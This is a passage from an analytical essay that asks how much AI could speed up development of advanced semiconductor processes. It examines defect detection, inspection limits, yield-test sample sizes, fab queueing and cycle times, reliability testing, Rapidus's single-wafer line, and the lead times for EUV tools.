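Random defects, such as particles from the air or a tool, can land anywhere. A model may estimate how often they occur if someone has measured the source, but engineers usually discover the source by examining wafers. Some defects are only partly random. For example, a deposit on a chamber wall may grow until it peels, scattering flakes at random. An AI might learn to predict the peeling from the number of wafers processed since the last cleaning, but probably only after it had happened a few times.

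Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, make a similar distinction between particles and parametric errors, in which a step goes outside its physical tolerance. They write that parametric errors are a more serious problem in new processes, because engineers don't yet understand the settings well. Joseph Ervin of Lam Research told Semiconductor Engineering that systematic defects also increase as chip technology becomes more complex. Both observations favour the optimists, because they suggest better understanding could prevent many of a new node's early defects. Particles probably cause a larger share of the defects that remain later.

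Small faults are hard to separate when several occur together. Price and Sutherland, of the inspection-tool maker KLA, modelled a 1,000-step process with a normal yield of 90%, in which each small fault cut the yield by 2% and lasted until engineers detected it on the tenth lot. If ten such faults overlapped and their losses compounded, the yield would fall to about 74%, although no single fault would stand out. An AI that monitored every tool might separate the faults sooner than an engineer who saw only the overall yield.

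### Inspection speed and resolution

Inspection tools can be fast or resolve fine detail, but not both. A wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres, and halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels needed to cover it. The table gives the time to scan one whole wafer at two illustrative speeds. The faster is plausible for an optical tool and the slower for a single electron beam.

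| Pixel width | Pixels per wafer | Time at 10 billion pixels per second | Time at 100 million pixels per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nanometres | 2.8 × 10^13 | 47 minutes | 3.3 days |
| 10 nanometres | 7.1 × 10^14 | 20 hours | 82 days |
| 5 nanometres | 2.8 × 10^15 | 3.3 days | 327 days |

Smaller pixels don't help an optical tool much once light blurs the details together. The tool can still detect a particle too small to see clearly, because the particle scatters some light. But for particles much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light falls with the sixth power of the diameter, so a particle half as wide scatters only 1/64 as much. A tool sensitive enough to detect it may also produce thousands of false alarms from harmless roughness.

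An electron beam can show details of a few nanometres, but at the speed in the table it would need almost 11 months to cover a wafer. Using 100 beams at once would reduce that to about three days. Fabs therefore scan large areas with light and use electron beams on small ones. Choosing where to look is desk work that AI could help with a lot. If AI could identify the riskiest 0.1% of the wafer, a single beam could scan that area with 5-nanometre pixels in about eight hours. The scan would miss defects in the other 99.9%, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for.

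Measuring takes time even with fast tools. Suppose a lot has 100 inspections during processing and each wafer takes 20 minutes to inspect. Inspecting two wafers each time adds about three days to the lot's processing time, while inspecting all 25 adds almost 35 days unless the fab buys more tools to run in parallel. So fabs inspect a sample. If a fault affects one wafer in every lot, a random sample of two will miss it in 92% of lots, and the fault will go unnoticed for 12 or 13 lots on average.

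More measurement can still save time overall. Semiconductor Digest's *Process Watch*, a series on inspection and process control, argues that it can reduce the number and length of learning cycles in early development. This is plausible, because a measurement taken right after an etch can reveal a problem months before the electrical test at the end. An AI that used measurements better might therefore recommend that the fab take more of them.

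### Estimating measurements from tool sensors

Virtual metrology gives engineers an estimate for wafers that they don't measure. A program takes the readings that a tool records for every wafer, such as gas flow, pressure and temperature, and predicts what a measurement would have found. In a simple version, the predicted thickness of a film is

thickness = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a sensor reading, and engineers fit the b values to wafers they have measured. Suppose thickness varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 1 nanometre, and the readings explain 80% of the variance. The prediction then has a typical error of √0.2, or about 0.45, nanometres. That may be accurate enough to adjust the next step for each of the 25 wafers in a lot, even if the fab has measured only two of them.

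The fitted values are reliable only while the tool behaves as it did before. Replacing a part or cleaning the chamber can change them, and a new recipe may need new ones. In volume production, a tool may run the same recipe thousands of times, which provides plenty of data, but during development engineers may change the recipe every week. A superhuman AI could use physics to update the model from fewer measured wafers. But if two wafers produce the same sensor readings and only one has residue at the bottom of a hole, no program can identify it from those readings.

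### How many wafers a yield test needs

Suppose engineers want to know whether a change has lowered the defect density from 0.10 to 0.09 per square centimetre, and they process an area A with each recipe. They expect 0.10 × A defects with the old recipe and 0.09 × A with the new one. If defects fall independently at random, the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the two numbers added together. For the expected difference to be twice its standard deviation,

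0.01 × A = 2√(0.19 × A), so A = 7,600 square centimetres

That is about 11 wafers per recipe, so one lot of 25, split between the two recipes, is enough. The engineers would expect to count 760 defects on the wafers made with one recipe and 684 on those made with the other.

Even if the improvement is real, the difference measured with the original 11 wafers per recipe will fall below two standard deviations about half the time. To have a 90% chance of exceeding that threshold, engineers need 29 wafers per recipe, or three lots in all. Counting dead chips instead of defects loses information, because a chip with three defects counts only once. For chips of 8 square centimetres, engineers would then need 16 wafers per recipe instead of the original 11.

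Clustering makes a bigger difference. Bohn cites research in which the variance of the defect count could be ten times the mean, whereas in the simple model they are equal. The engineers would then need 108 wafers with each recipe, or about nine lots altogether. A fab could start those lots within days of one another, but a full run takes about 120 days, so the extra wafers would add much less calendar time to a test like this than the wait for results.

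Real fabs can vary even more. Bohn collected the yield of every wafer in batches from five plants, two of which provided data from several periods. He simulated split-lot experiments by drawing two groups of 12 wafers at random from the same batch. Both groups had received the same treatment, so any difference between them was noise. He repeated this hundreds of times and calculated how often noise would make engineers reject a real improvement if they adopted whichever recipe had the higher average yield.

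| Real improvement in yield | Chance of rejecting it, least noisy data | Chance of rejecting it, noisiest data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

A single lot was little better than a coin toss at detecting a 1% improvement. For a 90% chance of the right answer, the plants would have needed between 41 and 630 lots. Reducing D0 from 0.10 to 0.09 also raises the yield of a 1-square-centimetre chip by about 1%, yet the simple calculation gave only 11 wafers per recipe to detect it. Bohn's plants used early-1990s technology, and a modern fab probably controls its process better. Still, the comparison shows how much larger an experiment may have to be when wafers differ for reasons that engineers haven't identified.

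One of Bohn's plants halved its noise in two years, which reduced the required number of batches from 148 to 41. AI might achieve a similar reduction by analyzing tool logs. If the logs explained three quarters of the variance between wafers, engineers could subtract that part and would need only a quarter as many wafers. This would save many wafers and much tool time, but it would save months only if the fab had lacked the capacity to run the larger experiment at once.

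Engineers need large samples to estimate how often a rare fault occurs, even when the data have little noise. If a fault appears on none of 3,000 wafers, they can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one wafer in 1,000.

### Wafers made, time or engineering effort

Economists often assume that learning depends on how much a company has produced. A typical learning curve has the form

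cost = c × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units produced so far, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled, which corresponds to a b of 0.32. At that rate, a company has to increase its cumulative output nearly ninefold to halve its cost. If learning required that much production, AI could do little to speed it up without a larger factory.

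However, output, time and engineering effort usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which of them lowers the cost. Cunningham and Shanthikumar (1996) also showed, in *Empirical results on the relationship between die yield and cycle time*, that averages over time exaggerate the correlation between high yields and short cycle times. One likely reason is that both improve as a fab gains experience, even if neither causes the other.

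Studies that look inside fabs give more weight to engineering. Appleyard and colleagues report a statistical analysis by Hatch and Mowery of how defect densities fell in fabs in several countries. Production volume was not the only influence on the pace of learning, as fabs also learned faster when they assigned more engineering resources to experiments and organised problem-solving, which reduced parametric defects in particular. Hatch and Mowery's later paper, *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), concludes that learning results from deliberate work and is not just a by-product of making chips. It also found that introducing new processes slowed learning on existing ones, because engineers were moved to fix the new ones. This is some of the best evidence for the optimists because it shows that engineers' attention was scarce, and AI could supply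 more of it.

In an example Bohn and Lapré give from one company, the amount of production needed to raise yield by ten percentage points ranged from less than 10 units to more than 200 (they disguised the units to protect the company's data). They attribute the range to many causes, including better systems for experiments, knowledge from other products and more resources at some times than at others. Such variation within one company shows that a fab doesn't have to process a fixed number of wafers to reach a given yield.

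Time doesn't guarantee learning either. In one of Bohn's plants, noise fell sharply between the first year of production and the middle of the second, but fell little further over the next 18 months. Time matters mainly because engineers have to wait for wafers. Bohn and Lapré say that results from even the highest-priority lots generally take more than a month, and that one fab could have 50 experiments in progress at once.

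None of these studies separates the effect of more thinking from that of more experiments, because a fab that assigns more engineers to a problem usually runs more split lots too. Like the record of Moore's Law, they can't show what a large increase in thinking alone would achieve.

Experience with one generation may also be of limited use for the next. Irwin and Klenow found only weak signs that it carried over, and in just two of their seven generations of memory chips. That fits the sceptics' view that a new node brings new problems, but the study measured whether past production lowered later costs, not what an AI could learn from the complete records of an earlier node. Appleyard and colleagues found that most critical problem-solving took place on the first version of a new memory generation and that smaller redesigns of the same chip had fewer problems, so knowledge seems to carry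 over well when the process stays similar.

Appleyard and colleagues found that fabs whose new processes began with very high defect densities had great difficulty catching up, especially with the smallest features. Weber (2002), in *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing*, used a numerical model to compare ways of making a fab more profitable and found that fast yield learning mattered most. The results also suggested that the key to fast yield learning was preparation early in process development. These findings support the earlier suggestion of running extra short loops before the first full run.

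Appleyard and colleagues compared eight manufacturing processes for the same generation of memory chips and estimated that entering the market late cost more than starting with poor yields. A company may therefore choose to begin production with a process it doesn't fully understand. If AI made early learning much faster, some companies might launch sooner, and others might launch on the same date with a better yield.

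### Yields at 2 nanometres and beyond

Companies publish little about their yields, and the available figures are hard to compare. Samsung began mass production of its first 2-nanometre process in 2025. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* put its reported yield at about 55%, below what the business needs to make a profit on leading nodes. By the simple yield formula, 55% would mean a D0 of 0.60 for a chip of 1 square centimetre, but only 0.075 for a chip of 8 square centimetres, so the yield is of little use for judging the process without the chip's size. Samsung's case does show that a node can be in mass production for months before its yield is satisfactory.

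Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said in 2024 that the defect density of the company's 18A process had fallen below 0.40 per square centimetre. At 0.40, the Poisson yield formula gives a yield of about 67% for a chip of 1 square centimetre and only 4% for one of 8 square centimetres. In April 2025, TSMC said that N2 had a lower defect density than N3 and N5 had at the same stage, but didn't publish the values. N2 still took about six years to develop, so a fast fall in defects late in development doesn't necessarily mean the whole node took less time.

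In July, Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage. AI may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that A14 reuses the nanosheet transistors TSMC first introduced with N2. Appleyard and colleagues found that processes with a larger share of new steps took longer to develop. A14 would be stronger evidence that AI sped up development if it were also well ahead of an earlier node that had reused its predecessor's type of transistor.

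Delays can be more informative than yields, because analysis can't begin until the wafers arrive, however fast it is. Tom's Hardware reported that Tesla's AI6 chip had slipped by about six months because an engineering run on Samsung's 2-nanometre line was delayed.

### What AI already does with defects

Fabs have used software to sort defects for decades, and neural networks now do much of the sorting. One network may sort microscope pictures into scratches, particles and broken wires, while another recognises patterns on wafer maps. Researchers often test map classifiers on WM-811K, a public collection of about 811,000 maps from real production, and many report accuracies above 90%. But about 85% of the labelled maps have no pattern, so a program that always answered "no pattern" would be right about 85% of the time. Accuracy on the rare patterns is more useful to an engineer, and a new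 process may produce patterns that no collection includes.

Hu and colleagues report some of the few published measurements of time saved. Their AI system reduced the average time to detect a fault from 7.4 hours to 1.2, and the time an engineer spent on the first assessment of each event from 72 minutes to 18. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83, compared with 0.59 for conventional monitoring. Hu works at DML Inc., which has the same name as the method, so an independent test would be useful.

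Detecting a fault six hours sooner saves little time directly, but it keeps other wafers out of the faulty tool, about 26 of them on a line that processes 100 a day. *Excursion Yield Loss and Cycle Time Reduction in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leachman and Ding, 2011) analyses a more serious case, in which inspection misses the fault and nobody notices it until the affected wafers reach the final test. If that takes 60 days, the same line will have processed 6,000 wafers with the faulty tool, including many that carry other teams' experiments. An AI that noticed the fault in the tool's logs on the first day could save two months of experiments. This may be one of the largest gains available from analysis alone, provided the logs contain some sign of the fault.

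Laura Matz of Merck KGaA told Semiconductor Engineering that, by initial estimates, the company's algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed in materials development. This is a supplier's early estimate, not the result of a published trial. Even if it is right, development time might not fall by half.

### Reliability tests of fixed length

A chip that works at first may still fail within a year. Current can slowly move metal atoms along a wire until the wire breaks, and a conducting path can form through an insulating film. Reliability tests use heat and raised voltage to speed up this wear. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, at 125 °C.

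For many kinds of wear, the effect of temperature follows the same exponential rule as a chemical reaction:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the energy barrier of the process that causes the wear, k is Boltzmann's constant, and both temperatures are in kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts and a chip normally runs at 55 °C, it ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C, so the 1,000 hours represent almost nine years of normal use.

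A hotter test can be much shorter. At 150 °C, the same chip would age 259 times as fast, so 300 hours would be enough, saving about four weeks. But heat affects different kinds of wear differently. If E were 0.3 electronvolts, 300 hours at 150 °C would be equivalent to only about 500 hours at 125 °C, or half the intended ageing. Too much heat can also cause failures that would never happen in use, for instance by damaging the chip's package.

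Raising the voltage can shorten tests even more. For some very thin insulating films, lifetime falls with roughly the 40th power of the voltage, so 5% more voltage makes the film fail about seven times as fast. Engineers stress simple test structures strongly enough to get results in hours or less, but converting those results to a lifetime in normal use is difficult. If the test voltage is 30% above the operating voltage, exponents of 35 and 45 give lifetimes that differ by a factor of 14. To find the right exponent for a new film, engineers have to test it at several voltages, and the tests closest to the operating voltage take longest.

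AI could shorten some tests of gradual change by predicting the final result from early measurements. If a transistor's threshold voltage drifts in proportion to the fifth root of time, its drift after 1,000 hours will be about 1.6 times its drift after 100. An AI that had confirmed this rule for a type of transistor could predict the 1,000-hour drift after about four days. This works less well for an insulator that shows little change until it suddenly breaks down.

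The number of chips tested also limits what engineers can conclude. A widely used standard requires 77 chips from each of three lots, with no failures. If all 231 pass, engineers can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the test. Customers may want much stronger assurance, particularly for cars. Any shorter test that an AI proposed would also need their approval.

A 1,000-hour test takes six weeks, or about 4% of the earlier 154-week schedule, and engineers can do other work while it runs. But if a test fails and the fix needs a new full run of 120 days and another 42 days of testing, the failure can delay qualification by more than five months. AI would therefore probably save more time by preventing a failure than by shortening the test.

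## How far wafer time and tool building can be shortened

When a chip fails a reliability test, most of the delay comes from the 120-day run that makes new wafers with the fix. Wafers spend most of those 120 days waiting, so a chipmaker could shorten the run by reorganising its fab, even without AI. The chipmaker has less control over the wait for a new kind of machine, which another company has to design and build.

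### Processing and waiting

The clearest measurement of the split between processing and waiting is more than 30 years old. *Exploring the limits of cycle time for VLSI processing* (Doering and Reed, 1994) describes an attempt to make a simple chip with 13 mask layers as fast as possible. The tools were altering the wafer for only 9.4 hours. The theoretical cycle time was 17.5 hours, which presumably includes loading the wafer and preparing the chambers. The actual cycle time was just under three days, about three quarters of which was queues and other delays.

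Ordinary fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*. At 1.5 days each, 80 layers take 120 days. Doering and Reed thought two hours per layer should be possible without queues, which would cut the time for 80 layers to about a week. That is probably too optimistic for a 2-nanometre process, because a mask layer now has more steps than it did in 1993, and some films grow only one layer of atoms at a time.

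Cycle time in modern fabs is commonly quoted as 2.5 to 5 times processing time. A 120-day run would then include 24 to 48 days of processing. The 120-day figure is uncertain, since Ishimaru wrote that an advanced wafer takes nearly six months to make.

Some of the processing time also depends on which process a fab chooses. In *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab*, Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi describe how the Japanese chipmaker Trecenti replaced a heating step of 10 to 20 minutes at about 1,000 °C with one of 20 seconds. To avoid gaps in the film, the company had to change its deposition method and the layer beneath the film. It also cut cleaning time to a tenth by adding chemicals to a cleaning solution. An AI that understood the chemistry could look for such substitutions at every slow step, but somebody would have to test each one on wafers.

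### Why a busy fab has long queues

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting in front of machines, as the engineering website EmbeddedRelated explains. Suppose a tool takes an hour per lot on average, but both the processing times and the gaps between arrivals vary at random. If the tool is busy for a share u of the time, the simplest queueing model gives

average time at the tool = 1 hour / (1 − u)

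| Share of time the tool is busy | Average time at the tool, including processing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 95% | 20 hours |

A tool that is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to catch up when several lots arrive together. If a tool is busy 90% of the time, sending it a ninth fewer lots would lower that to 80%, and lots would get through in half the time. But an EUV machine costs roughly $200 million, so a chipmaker making wafers for sale wants to keep it busy and accepts the queue. The chipmaker has more reason to keep spare capacity on a development line, because the time saved could bring a whole node forward.

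Queues also depend on how irregular the work is. A common approximation is

waiting time ≈ V × u / (1 − u) × processing time

V measures how irregular arrivals and processing are. It is 1 in the example and would be 0 if every lot arrived exactly on schedule and took exactly an hour. At 90% utilisation, halving V cuts the wait from nine hours to four and a half without new tools. AI could reduce V by predicting breakdowns and releasing each lot when the tools ahead will be free.

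*Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors*, from the fab software company INFICON, tallies what people in fabs blame for long cycle times, based on more than 20 years of website visitors' answers to an open question. Downtime came up 50 times, heavy loading of tools 46 times and variability 41 times. Holds, in which a lot stops until someone decides what to do with it, came up only 12 times. These are opinions, mostly about production, and a development line probably has more holds. But they suggest that slow decisions by engineers cause only a small part of the waiting in an ordinary fab.

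The industry has been trying to cut the waiting for years. In 2023, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* set a target of halving cycle time by reducing waste such as waiting, but forecast delays because of the economy and slow progress on standards for measuring it. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs are much better run and have much better tools than they used to, yet chips take longer to make because process complexity has grown even faster. Added complexity at the next node could likewise offset some of the time AI saves on the current one.

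### Letting some lots go first

A fab can speed up a few lots without changing anything else by letting them jump the queue. In the example with a tool that is 90% busy, suppose a tenth of the lots have priority, so the tool always takes one of them next if any are waiting. Those lots would spend about 2 hours at the tool instead of 10, and the others about 10.9. If half the lots had priority, they would still spend only about 2.6 hours there, but the rest would spend about 17.4.

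*Modeling and Simulation of a Semiconductor Manufacturing Fab for Cycle Time Analysis* (Shinde) found the same trade-off in a simulated fab that made two Intel processors. A priority rule sped up one product and slowed the other, compared with serving lots in order of arrival.

Chipmakers sell this kind of priority to customers. In *Durations of process steps?*, a discussion on the SemiWiki forum, one participant estimated that getting samples of a 5-nanometre chip as fast as possible adds less than 20% to the cost of the masks and less than 5% to the one-off cost of developing the chip. A forum post is weak evidence, but if the estimate is roughly right, a chipmaker can afford priority for much of its own development work.

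Chipmakers may already give their development lots priority, but they don't publish how many. If most of N2's development lots had priority, they took less than the typical 120 days, and AI would have less waiting left to remove. Bohn and Lapré remark that even the most urgent lots generally take more than a month, which suggests a rough limit for an ordinary fab. An AI in charge of the schedule could bring more lots closer to that limit, but going far below it would require a different kind of production line.

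### One wafer at a time

Most fabs still process wafers in large batches at some steps. A furnace may hold a hundred wafers or more, so the first lot to arrive waits for enough others to fill it. The whole batch then reaches the next tool at once and forms a new queue. Even at tools that process wafers one at a time, each wafer waits for the rest of its lot. If each wafer takes two minutes, a 25-wafer lot takes 50 minutes, and every wafer spends 48 of them waiting for the others. Reducing the lot to 13 wafers cuts the total to 26 minutes.

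Texas Instruments tested the alternative in the programme behind Doering and Reed's result. *A Few Challenges in the Evolution of Semiconductor Device/Manufacturing Technology* reports that the programme lasted five years and cost more than $100 million, partly paid for by the US military. Trecenti later built a whole fab without batch tools. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reports that Trecenti once made a 25-layer chip in 5.8 days, though it normally took about a day per layer. The Rapidus rows below assume 80 mask layers, because the company has not published the number.

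| Line | Mask layers | Cycle time | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments experiment, 1993 | 13 | under 3 days | about 5.5 hours |
| Trecenti, record | 25 | 5.8 days | 5.6 hours |
| Typical advanced fab | 80 | 120 days | 36 hours |
| Rapidus, claimed | 80 | 50 days | 15 hours |
| Rapidus, claimed for urgent lots | 80 | 15 days | 4.5 hours |

Rapidus is therefore promising to run urgent lots slightly faster per layer than these records, on a far more complicated process. Its claim for normal lots, a 58% cut from 120 days to 50, is less extreme. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) includes a simulation from 2000 in which processing every wafer singly cut cycle time by 40%, and by 60% when lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. The simulation came from a paper by Atsuyoshi Koike, now Rapidus's chief executive, so it isn't independent support for the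 claim.

Processing wafers one at a time also lets engineers learn more from each lot. A furnace gives every wafer the same treatment, whereas single-wafer tools can give each of the 25 wafers in a lot a different recipe at any step. Rapidus expects to collect about 100 times as much data this way, and an AI could use that data to find the causes of faults.

According to Semiconductor Digest, Bob Doering, who managed the Texas Instruments programme, predicted in 1993 that nearly all chipmaking could be done one wafer at a time by the end of that decade. More than 30 years later, Rapidus still advertises this approach as what sets it apart. Cost is one reason other chipmakers have not fully adopted it. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says that some tools process fewer wafers this way, which makes production more expensive and could lengthen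 cycle times. Established fabs are also slow to switch because engineers must redevelop each step they replace. These objections matter more for a production fab than for a development line, where a chipmaker might pay several times as much per wafer to get results two months sooner.

### Fast wafers and slow progress at Rapidus

Rapidus is the first test of whether such a line speeds up development of a 2-nanometre process, and the early results are poor. In November, 16 months after Rapidus announced working transistors, Bloomberg's sources said it had missed a summer deadline for making working SRAM memory cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). An SRAM cell normally has only six transistors, but they must match closely and be wired together.

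At 50 days per run, 16 months is enough for almost ten full runs, one after another. Runs for memory cells can be even shorter, because the cells don't need all of a chip's wiring layers. Either the line has been running much more slowly than Rapidus promised, or fast runs were not enough to solve the problem. The sources also said that Rapidus was still trying to control dust in its cleanroom. If particles are ruining the cells, the engineers have to find where the particles come from before a faster line can help much.

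By comparison, TSMC's yield on a 256-megabit SRAM test chip was above 50% in April 2023, about two and a half years before volume production of N2. The yield passed 80% a year later and 90% in May 2025. Rapidus declined to discuss technical details but told reporters that it still aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, according to UDN's *日本晶片國家隊前路坎坷 Rapidus 2奈米技術卡關…上市恐延宕*. To meet even the later date, it would have to go from no reported working cells to mass production in 16 months, about half the time TSMC took from a yield above 50%.

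Rapidus is a new company with a new fab and a process it learned from IBM, so its trouble may have little to do with how it handles wafers. TSMC might do much better with the same line. But a short cycle time evidently doesn't guarantee fast learning, which matters as much for sceptics who treat the 120-day run as the main obstacle as it does for optimists.

### What a faster line is worth to an AI

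The earlier 154-week schedule allowed 12 weeks for making wafers in each of its eight cycles. The table shows the total if wafers instead take 7 weeks, which Rapidus claims for normal lots, or 2 weeks, which it claims for urgent ones.

| Weeks to make the wafers | Total with 3 weeks of analysis per cycle | Total with instant analysis | Speed-up from instant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 154 | 130 | 1.18 |
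| 7 | 114 | 90 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 74 | 50 | 1.48 |

Instant analysis saves less than a sixth of the schedule at current wafer times, but about a third if wafers take two weeks. A chipmaker with superhuman AI would therefore have more reason than today's companies to pay for a fast line, since analyzing each result would no longer take three weeks. This is a reasonable argument for the optimists, because the cost-saving practices of fabs run by people are a poor guide to how a company with superhuman AI would run one.

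In the fastest case, tools and qualification take up 26 of the remaining 50 weeks. Cutting the wafer time further would achieve little unless the chipmaker also shortened those 26 weeks.

### More lines at once

A chipmaker could also build one or more extra development lines. Duplicate lines let engineers test more variants at the same time, and they shorten queues. If two lines evenly split the work that kept one line's tools 90% busy, the tools on each line are 45% busy, and the average time at a tool in the earlier example falls from ten hours to 1.8.

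Extra lines don't shorten a series of tests in which each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose engineers must choose a metal for a contact, then a cleaning step that suits the metal, then a heat treatment that suits both. If each choice needs a full run of 120 days, the three choices take 360 days however many lines there are.

The engineers could avoid waiting by testing every combination at once. Three choices with four options each give 64 combinations, which would fit on three lots and take one run. Ten such choices give more than a million combinations, which would need about 42,000 lots at one wafer per combination. If an AI could rule out all but the most promising combinations, a few extra lines could replace several rounds of testing.

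This works only when engineers know the options in advance. If the first run reveals an unexpected residue, no line will have tested a way to remove it. Two etching tools of the same model may also give slightly different results with the same recipe, so a solution found on one line may need adjusting on another. An AI could learn to correct for the differences, but it would need wafers from both lines to measure them.

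### Changes that need a new machine

Engineers can make many changes with the tools they have. They can alter a recipe within minutes, and may be able to add a new gas or replace a chamber part within weeks or months. Other changes have to wait for a machine that the fab doesn't own or that nobody has built.

The choice of a new EUV resist can determine whether a process change needs a different tool or only wafer time. In the lithography chapter of its roadmap, IEEE (2023) describes metal-based resists as promising and says that fabs can deposit them wet or dry. A fab may be able to apply a wet resist with its existing coating tool, but a dry one needs a deposition tool at that step. An AI trying to save time might choose a slightly worse resist because it could start testing it the next day.

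EUV lithography is the extreme case of slow tool development. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to guide the light with mirrors in a vacuum. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made this way in 1986. In 1997, Intel and other companies began paying American national laboratories to develop the method. ASML delivered two demonstration machines to research centres in 2006 and a pre-production model in 2010. TSMC didn't use EUV in volume production until 2019, 33 years after the first images and 13 years after the demonstration machines.

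Much of the delay after 2006 came from the light source, which fires a laser at tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. In the early 2010s, sources were far too weak to expose wafers at a profitable rate, and ASML didn't demonstrate the 250 watts it wanted until 2017. Engineers had to work out how the tin plasma behaved, how to hit each drop and how to keep tin off the mirrors. Better theory and simulation could have saved some of those years, but engineers would still have had to build and install hardware to test each promising idea, then run it long enough to see whether it failed.

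The successor to the first EUV machines has an NA of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which reduces the narrowest printable line from about 10 nanometres to about 6. ASML took a stake in the optics business of the German company Zeiss in 2016 to help pay for the new mirrors. It began shipping the first customer machine to Intel in December 2023. Intel finished assembling it in April 2024 and then had to calibrate it. At the end of 2025, chipmakers were still preparing these machines for production. The second generation therefore also took about a decade, although ASML already had the light source and years of experience with customers.

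A chipmaker can sometimes avoid waiting for new machines. TSMC decided that A14 didn't need the new machines, and it can print finer patterns with the old ones by using several exposures. IEEE thinks a further increase in NA is possible but might be less effective than repeated exposures with existing types of machine. Repeated exposures add steps per wafer and lengthen the cycle time. An AI that was good at finding such alternatives could keep development going for several nodes without new kinds of machine, though each node would probably be harder to make than the last.

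### Building and installing a machine that already exists

Once a design works, the delay is shorter. Most of it is the lead time for an EUV machine, which Coleman puts at 12 to 18 months. ASML reported sales of 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, fewer than Coleman's essay assumes. At that rate, a shortage could delay new production fabs for years. But a development line needs only one or two machines, and a chipmaker can move those to the front of its own orders.

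ASML assembles and tests each machine at its factory, then takes it apart, ships it and reassembles it in the fab. Rapidus received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and exposed its first wafer about three months later, according to Fierce Sensors' *Rapidus rising*. Converge Digest dates the first exposure to April 2025 and the first lot to June, about 21 months after Rapidus began building the fab in September 2023.

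These delays are fairly short compared with six years of development, and a chipmaker can order known machines long before it needs them. The wait matters more when an experiment shows that the fab needs a tool nobody had planned for. If the machine has a 12-month lead time and takes three months to install, the fab waits 15 months before it can run the first wafer. An AI with better judgement might foresee the need earlier or find an alternative, and a company in a hurry might buy machines in case they turn out to be useful.

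### Bringing toolmakers and chipmakers together

Usually the toolmaker develops a new tool, then the chipmaker tries it in a full process, finds problems that the toolmaker couldn't see and sends it back for changes. If each company needed four years, the tool would reach production after eight years, or after four if they could work entirely in parallel.

At EPIC, Applied Materials' new research centre in Silicon Valley, chipmakers' engineers work on new tools alongside the company's own staff instead of waiting for a finished product. Applied Materials claims that this path from early research to production can be about twice as fast. However, the company wants to sell this service, and the centre is too new to have taken any technology from the first experiments to a working fab.

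Still, the idea is sensible and has precedents. In 2024, ASML and the Belgian research centre imec opened a joint laboratory in the Netherlands where chipmakers could try resists and masks on the new EUV machine before their own arrived. The savings are limited because the toolmaker may redesign the chamber of an unfinished tool, and the chipmaker may then have to tune its recipes again.

AI could make this kind of cooperation easier by tracking every change on both sides and predicting which of the chipmaker's results would still hold after a redesign. But a toolmaker sells to competing chipmakers, and each of them would still worry that what it teaches the toolmaker will end up in a rival's fab.

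### Robots and construction run by AI

The arguments so far assume that people do the physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI would speed up this work too, first by directing human workers and later through robots that build more robots.

The first of these stages needs no robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell each one what to do next. Forethought estimates that better individual work, better-run companies and office workers moving to manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. The estimate relies partly on differences in pay between American labourers and on how far the best companies outperform the average. A leading fab is already one of the best-run factories in the world, so the gain there would surely be smaller. But downtime came first in INFICON's tally, and technicians might get tools running again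 much sooner if AI guided them through every repair.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers. Forethought estimates how fast the number of robots could double by comparing factories' annual output with the value of their equipment. American manufacturing annually produces about half the value of its physical capital, so if all its output went into more capital, that capital would double in about two years. Abundant AI labour might make this two to four times as fast. Forethought therefore suggests a first doubling time of about a year, although it gives "a few years" elsewhere in the same analysis. After that, robots would become cheaper and doublings faster, with an eventual limit of days or weeks per doubling.

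If the number of robots and machines doubled every year, a chipmaker could soon have as many development lines as it wanted. Toolmakers could build and test many prototypes at once, and robots working around the clock could install a machine in less than three months. This would reduce the time spent waiting in queues and for new tools, which thinking alone can't remove.

Forethought raises some of the objections itself. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building such factories in weeks, about 50 times as fast as now. Forethought expects that to be very expensive and perhaps impossible without considerable technological progress. It also expects physical work to speed up later than AI research. It suggests that some technologies may not accelerate until the industrial expansion has begun, because they lack the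 infrastructure for experiments. Process development could be one of them.

An average over all of manufacturing is also a poor guide to the machines chipmaking depends on. A factory that makes ordinary equipment can't switch to making mirrors for EUV machines, which only Zeiss supplies. Robots could copy Zeiss's production lines, but only after learning skills that few people have. Copying also doesn't help when a process needs a machine that doesn't exist yet. Its designers would have to build a prototype, find its faults and build another. Robots could shorten each round, but the rounds would still have to happen one after another.

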